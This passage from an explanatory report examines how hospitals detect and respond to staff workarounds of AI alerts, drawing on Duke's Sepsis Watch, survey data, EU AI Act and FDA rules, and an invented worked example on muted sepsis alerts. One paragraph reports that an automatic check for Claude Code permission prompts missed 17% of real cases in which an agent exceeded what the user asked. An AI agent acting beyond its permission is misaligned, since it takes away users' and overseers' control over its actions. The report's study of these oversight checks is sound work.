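The survey reveals almost nothing about what the monitoring covers. Respondents, usually chief information officers, reported what share of models had undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", but the survey defined neither term. A hospital that recalculates an AUC once a year and one that sends observers to the wards could both have answered "all models".

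Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts in medical AI. Most of the experts' institutions monitored models ad hoc. One informatics chief said that the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier and had started with a yearly check. Where there were dashboards, they generally tracked changes in the model's predictions and its performance by race and gender, so they would not show nurses clearing alerts in batches. The researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. Their sample is small and doesn't represent hospitals in general, but most of the interviewees would probably have known if their institution had a good plan.

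In the national survey, 74% of the hospitals using predictive AI said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluating it. This may mean that oversight is thorough, or that each group assumes another is doing the work. Owens and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which many professions take part but nobody is responsible for maintenance. They add that hospitals have some incentive not to look, because they aren't always liable for harm they claim not to have known about.

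The monitoring figures also exclude chatbots and writing assistants. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which analyses the same survey, confirms that the questions about local evaluation covered only predictive AI. The omission is sizeable because about 30% of the health systems in a Deloitte survey use generative AI at scale in some areas, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The American Hospital Association (2026) is asking hospitals about AI again this year.

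## Deciding what to do about a workaround

An organisation that finds a workaround has five choices, which it can combine. For example, a hospital might forbid the workaround this week and spend the next three months redesigning the alert that led to it.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What the organisation then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the workaround officially | It corrects a real fault, and others can see when staff use it | Write it into the procedure, train staff and test the result |
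| Redesign the tool | The obstacle is in the software or its rules, and someone is able to change them | Test the new version and check that the workaround stops |
| Forbid the workaround | It could cause severe harm, corrects no fault and is easy to detect | Remove the pressure that led to it and keep checking |
| Retest the system as staff use it | Nobody knows how much the workaround matters, and any harm in the meantime would be slight | Set a date for the result and decide beforehand what would count as failure |
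| Withdraw the system | It could cause severe harm and has no quick fix, or it does no better than ordinary care | Restore the earlier procedure, with enough staff to carry it out |

The more severe the possible harm, the sooner the organisation has to act. If nurses are scanning copied wristbands, one mix-up could kill a patient, so the hospital needs a second identity check the same day, even if moving the drug refrigerator later turns out to solve the problem.

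Forbidding a workaround that corrects a real fault can hurt people. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis flag at a Nevada hospital for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told a colleague to start intravenous fluids. The woman was a dialysis patient, for whom extra fluid can be dangerous, and a clinician intervened. A rule that staff must always follow the flag would have made it harder for the clinician to intervene.

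When staff are right about a fault, the organisation can make their correction official. According to AHRQ, a federal health-research agency, the Pennsylvania health system WellSpan switched off its sepsis alerts for the period just after surgery, when vital signs often resemble sepsis even in patients who don't have it. But staff can be mistaken, like the Colorado caseworkers who expected the risk score to reflect criminal records. They can also get used to working around a fault that someone ought to fix. In *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, Ruckenstein describes doctors in Finland who made corrective clicks and workflow fixes after a new data platform launched, but the fixes did not restore stability and people learned little from them.

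A ban works only if the organisation can see whether people obey it. The organisation can block a muting button, but it can't see staff using a chatbot on their private phones, and a ban may make them stop mentioning the chatbot rather than stop using it.

### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch, the Duke University model that later did well on records from Ohio, depended on work its designers hadn't planned. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied its introduction for two years and described this work in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a report for the research institute Data & Society.

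Duke's previous warning system sent pop-ups directly to front-line staff. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system fired more than 100 times a day for some patients and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The team therefore sent Sepsis Watch's scores to rapid response nurses, who normally give extra help with patients at risk of deteriorating. The nurses monitored the emergency department's patients on an iPad from another part of the hospital. When the model rated a patient as high-risk or already septic, a nurse was to phone the senior emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat. At the chosen threshold, nurses could expect about four in five high-risk flags to be false.

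The procedure reversed the usual chain of command. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023), one nurse recalled thinking "Are you kidding me?" on learning that nurses would be calling senior doctors, most of whom they had never met. Doctors asked why the model had flagged a patient, and the nurses couldn't tell them because the model gives no reasons. In interviews for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020), nurses said some doctors worried that they could be sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

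The nurses found their own ways to make the calls succeed. They read the patient's chart first so that they could discuss the case. Sendak and colleagues, who built the system, had not included this step in the design. The nurses also grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling just before a shift change and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Hao writes that they settled on a single call a day. Sandhu's interviews with eight nurses and seven doctors include the grouping but no daily limit. Such a limit would have wasted much of the warning time, because the condition develops within hours.

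These were workarounds, since nurses were supposed to call immediately about each high-risk patient, according to WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. They got doctors to listen, but Sandhu found that nurses who felt they knew too little about a patient sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before calling. If the model flags a patient five hours before sepsis and the nurse waits two hours, the doctor gets three hours' warning, while an accuracy study still records five.

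Duke responded by redesigning the procedure. It stopped requiring a call when doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, and gave nurses more space for written comments. It also changed its training and documentation after Elish found that staff were inventing explanations for the scores. One nurse, for example, wrongly believed that the model searched the record for keywords.

Elish and Watkins call what the nurses did "repair work" because the new tool had disrupted working relationships that somebody then had to mend. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes nurses using their knowledge of the team's schedules and judging doctors' moods by asking how they were, none of which a model's AUC measures.

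### How much the nurses contributed

Since Sepsis Watch launched in November 2018, the hospital has doubled its compliance with a federal standard for treating sepsis within three hours, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the system. This is Duke's own before-and-after figure, and other improvements in sepsis care could have contributed to the increase.

The model may not have been the main reason care improved. In *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the study, Royer (2020) notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis in doctors' minds. One emergency doctor told Sandhu about imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses looking down from upstairs and waiting for their call. To separate the effect of the calls from that of the model, a hospital could have the same nurses make the same kind of calls every day, using the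 model to choose patients on randomly selected days and a simple conventional score on the others.

A study of a different model also suggests that the nurse's role matters. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that the in-hospital death rate for sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced an alert. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses reported telling the doctor about their concern, which happened in about 55% of cases. The study did not randomize which cases nurses passed on, so they may have chosen the clearest ones, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

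### When the nurses leave or the tool moves

Dina Sarro, who co-led Duke's rapid response nurses, later moved to another health system, and Duke licensed the tool to the startup Cohere Med. The accuracy results don't depend on who makes the phone calls, but the evidence of faster treatment does, because it came from the model and the nurses together.

Suppose the model flags 80 of every 100 sepsis patients in time. At a hospital with experienced nurses, doctors act on 60% of those warnings, so 48 patients get earlier treatment. At a second hospital, which sends the same model's warnings as pop-ups, doctors act on 15%, so 12 patients do, even though the model's sensitivity is 80% at both hospitals. The first hospital's number could fall towards 12 if its experienced nurses left and nobody had taught their replacements to read the chart first.

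The Ohio validation by Valan and colleagues tested only the scores, so it can't show what would happen there without Duke's nurses. One of the Duke project's leads says in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) that the model itself would need further validation before another hospital used it. The one-page "Model Facts" sheet that Duke wrote for clinicians tells new users to test the model on local data first and advises against using it in intensive care without further evaluation. It also says to stop using the model if clinical staff raise concerns about how people are using it.

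A hospital adopting such a tool should add the nurses' work to its list of test conditions, for example "an experienced nurse reads the chart and phones the senior doctor within 30 minutes". It needs to pay for that time and train more than one person to do the work. When several of the nurses leave, the hospital should measure again how often and how quickly doctors act on the warnings, even if the software hasn't changed.

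### Evidence on remedies

Muting reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate, as Wong and colleagues point out. Tiered alerts reserve the strongest interruption for the highest risk. Ochsner Health (2024), in Louisiana, sends different sepsis advisories for very-high, high and "watch" levels of risk, and remote nurses can monitor a shared list. The design is sensible, but describing it doesn't show that it works. The results from the Shanghai hospital's three tiers don't settle whether tiering works either, because doctors had no choice at the top tier.

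*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reviewed prediction models in clinical use but did not pool the results because the studies differed too much in design, setting and outcome. The best-supported approach is probably to have someone screen the alerts and pass on those that matter, as at Duke. But the evidence for this approach comes mostly from before-and-after studies, and the screening takes up a nurse's time.

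**Approved chatbots or bans.** The case for providing an approved chatbot, like the case for banning chatbots, rests mainly on opinion and on the reasons people give in surveys. Some health workers in the Wolters Kluwer survey used unapproved tools because they had no suitable approved one. This suggests that an approved chatbot would replace some of that use, but doesn't show how much. After the Victorian child-protection case, the privacy regulator ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools. Blocking can at least stop casual use on work devices.

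A ban is easier to justify where one bad answer could cause serious harm, such as in a court report about a child's safety. For routine letters, approving a chatbot lets the organisation test it, control its settings and keep records. A health system could compare the two policies by introducing an approved chatbot at a randomly chosen half of its clinics first, and running the coin-toss survey at all of them before and after.

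**Automatic checks instead of human approval.** The evidence for this option is better. Anthropic reported that its automatic replacement for Claude Code's permission prompts missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The human testers missed a far larger share of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the commands were different, and 52 cases is a small sample. A company should test both its staff and the automatic check on the same planted commands, and count the harmless commands that each one blocks.

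An automatic check can also enforce a step that people or agents skip. One such check made agents read their messages before placing a group order. But these checks cover only what their designers thought of, so a person should still approve a payment to a stranger's bank account.

### Who has to act, and what the law requires

The people who find a workaround often can't fix its cause. A ward nurse can report that an alert is useless, but only the hospital's IT staff can change its threshold, and only the vendor can change the model. The hospital therefore needs one named person with the authority to pause the system and to get an answer from the vendor.

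The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 covers deployers of high-risk systems. They must:

- follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative
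- monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed could present a serious risk
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from deployers. A provider can't analyse a workaround it doesn't know about, so hospitals should report workarounds even when no patient has been harmed.

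These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that the Council finally approved in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that ranks job applicants, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Mills (*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including many medical devices, they will apply from August 2028. A sepsis alert will often belong to this later group. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mainly gave the EU more time. Meanwhile, European medical-device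 law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products in use.

In the United States, what a hospital should do about a workaround depends largely on whether the software counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes some decision-support software if it meets certain conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised at least one sepsis tool, and *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) reports its validation. Duke's team, by contrast, says Sepsis Watch is not a diagnostic device. A hospital should ask its vendor in writing whether its alert counts as a medical device.

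If the alert counts as a medical device, the hospital has ten working days to report any death the alert may have caused or contributed to, to the FDA and the manufacturer. The hospital must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These rules apply after something has gone wrong, and they don't require hospitals to check routinely whether nurses are reading the alerts.

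Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that ignores the instructions for use will breach Article 26. One that substantially modifies a system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, also takes on the provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A muting period within the range the developer allows would have neither consequence. In the US, the FDA generally doesn't restrict how clinicians use a device that is legally on the market, so an unintended use is not automatically illegal. But the FDA's authorisation doesn't cover that use, and an injured patient's lawyer could ask why the hospital relied on tests of a different one. A hospital that rewrites the software may also be treated as a manufacturer.

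### A hospital finds that nurses are muting its sepsis alerts

Suppose a hospital analyst notices that nurses on the general wards are muting most sepsis alerts until the end of the shift by choosing "patient already under review" from the menu. Hospital procedure allows this only if a doctor is treating the patient for sepsis, and many of these patients are not being treated for it. The figures in this example are invented.

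On the first day, the chief nursing officer, whom the hospital put in charge of the alert, treats the muting as a possible danger to patients. She asks the rapid response team to review every muted patient whose score has risen by 20 points or more, and tells ward staff that nobody will be disciplined for explaining what they do. Two nurses check recent sepsis deaths for muted alerts. If they find a death that the alert may have contributed to, and the software is a device, the ten-day reporting period applies.

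In the first two weeks, interviews and a day of observation on each ward show that the nurses have a good reason for the workaround. The software keeps alerting them about patients who are already on antibiotics, and each alert takes a minute to clear. But the menu option they use to silence these alerts also silences new warnings about patients nobody has assessed. That is dangerous, so adopting the workaround unchanged is a poor choice.

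In the third week, the analyst replays a year of stored scores, including those of 400 patients who developed sepsis on these wards. She counts an alert as useful only if it would have come at least an hour before sepsis and before clinicians acted. The proposed rule sends no alerts about patients already on sepsis treatment, limits muting to four hours and lets an alert through if the score jumps by 20 points.

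| Rule | Alerts a day | Useful alerts per 100 sepsis patients | Share staff act on | Patients helped per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No muting | 40 | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Muting as nurses use it | 12 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Proposed rule | 16 | 56 | Unknown | Unknown |

The 30% comes from the months before muting became common, and the 50% from the latest quarter. Something else may have changed between the two periods, so the difference between 18 and 20 patients is too small to rely on. Still, the hospital has no good reason to expect simply forbidding muting to help. A ban would restore 20 useful alerts per 100 sepsis patients, but also bring back the 28 extra alerts a day that led nurses to stop responding.

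The proposed rule will help more patients than the current practice if staff act on more than 36% (20 / 56) of its useful alerts. The chief nursing officer writes that figure down before the trial begins. She also tells the vendor about the muting and confirms that the new rule is within the settings the vendor allows.

For the next six months, the hospital uses the new rule on a randomly chosen half of the wards. The other wards keep the current arrangement, with the rapid response team still reviewing muted patients whose scores jump. The hospital can expect about 100 sepsis patients and 56 useful alerts on the trial wards. If staff act on 28 of those alerts, the rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 63%, which just excludes 36%. A shorter trial would probably be inconclusive. The hospital also compares time to antibiotics and deaths between the two groups of wards,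 although it would need far more patients to detect a modest difference in deaths.

If staff act on half of the useful alerts and patients on the trial wards get antibiotics no later than other patients, the hospital adopts the rule everywhere and removes the old menu option. If the rate is close to 36%, it extends the trial. If staff still ignore most alerts, it tries having a nurse screen them, as at Duke, provided it can pay for one on every shift. If patients are still not treated sooner than on wards without the alert, the hospital switches the alert off and spends the money on more frequent checks by nurses.
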